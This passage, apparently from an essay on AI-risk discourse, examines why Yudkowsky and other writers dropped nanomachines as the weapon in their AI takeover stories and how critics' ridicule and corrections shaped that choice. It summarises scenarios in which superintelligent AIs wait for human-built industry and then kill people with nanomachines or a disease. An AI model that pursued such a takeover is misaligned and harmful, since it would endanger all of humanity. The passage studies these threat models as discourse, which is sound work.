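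The scenario combines features of fast and gradual takeoff. Its AIs become superintelligent before the world has changed much, as Yudkowsky expects. They then wait while people build the industry they need, as AIs do in gradual stories. Yudkowsky's AI has to use nanomachines to build that industry itself.

Byrnes, who expects as sudden a takeoff as Yudkowsky does, also told his story without nanomachines, though he still thinks a superintelligence could make them. By 2025, then, three prominent writers had each told a story of human extinction that did not use nanomachines as the weapon. None had said that the machines were impossible, and all three still expected superintelligence to arrive suddenly, so a change of view about takeoff can't explain their choice.

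### Telling criticism from mockery

By 2025 Yudkowsky had dropped "diamondoid bacteria", an expression that misused a technical term, and had corrected what he said about ribosomes and strong bonds. The supplement still told readers to expect microscopic factories that copy themselves, which is the part that sounds like science fiction. A writer giving in to mockery would have removed that part whether or not it was wrong. Yudkowsky's changes to the chemistry look much more like a response to criticism, because they corrected mistakes.

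Ridicule and technical criticism are still hard to separate, because they often came from the same people. Near the end of a careful post about chemistry, bhauth imagined someone objecting that a superintelligence might find a solution bhauth had missed, and replied by asking what would happen if it found a friendly unicorn that granted three wishes. titotal argued that readers who know some chemistry will notice a confident mistake about proteins, distrust everything else the speaker says and leave, while people who can't spot the mistake will stay. If that is right, correcting the chemistry also reduces the mockery, so a writer might do it to be accurate, to avoid ridicule, or both.

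The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had attracted ridicule. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, called it "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Carlsmith had also been willing to mention this strangest version of the story in public. In an essay about how unreal AI risk could feel, he listed it among the images that had given him that feeling, although he thought such things might still happen.

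Yudkowsky's attitude to social pressure makes simple embarrassment a less likely explanation in his case. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he accused Open Philanthropy of settling, before the release of ChatGPT, on whatever opinions would earn it the right balance of approving and contemptuous looks. He was talking about predictions of when powerful AI would arrive, and he did not mention weapons. He thought social pressure could distort an organisation's beliefs without anybody being dishonest. He also said that a donor had once given him enough money that he felt freer to speak his mind.

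His choice of a disease as the lead example in 2025 is harder to interpret than his change of wording. He gave a reason for the wording, and critics had pointed out particular mistakes. But the supplement shows that he still thought nanomachines likely, so the critics had not convinced him that the example was false. His audience had also changed. In the early 2020s his institute mostly stopped running technical workshops and turned to warning the world, and the book was for general readers, who already know what a disease can do. He may have wanted to spare them an unfamiliar premise or to avoid putting them off, and either aim could explain the choice of a disease.

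Yudkowsky made all of these changes in 2023 or later, so they can't have influenced what Christiano published in 2019 or Carlsmith in 2021. The changes show that a writer can expect a fast takeoff and still move nanomachines out of the main story.
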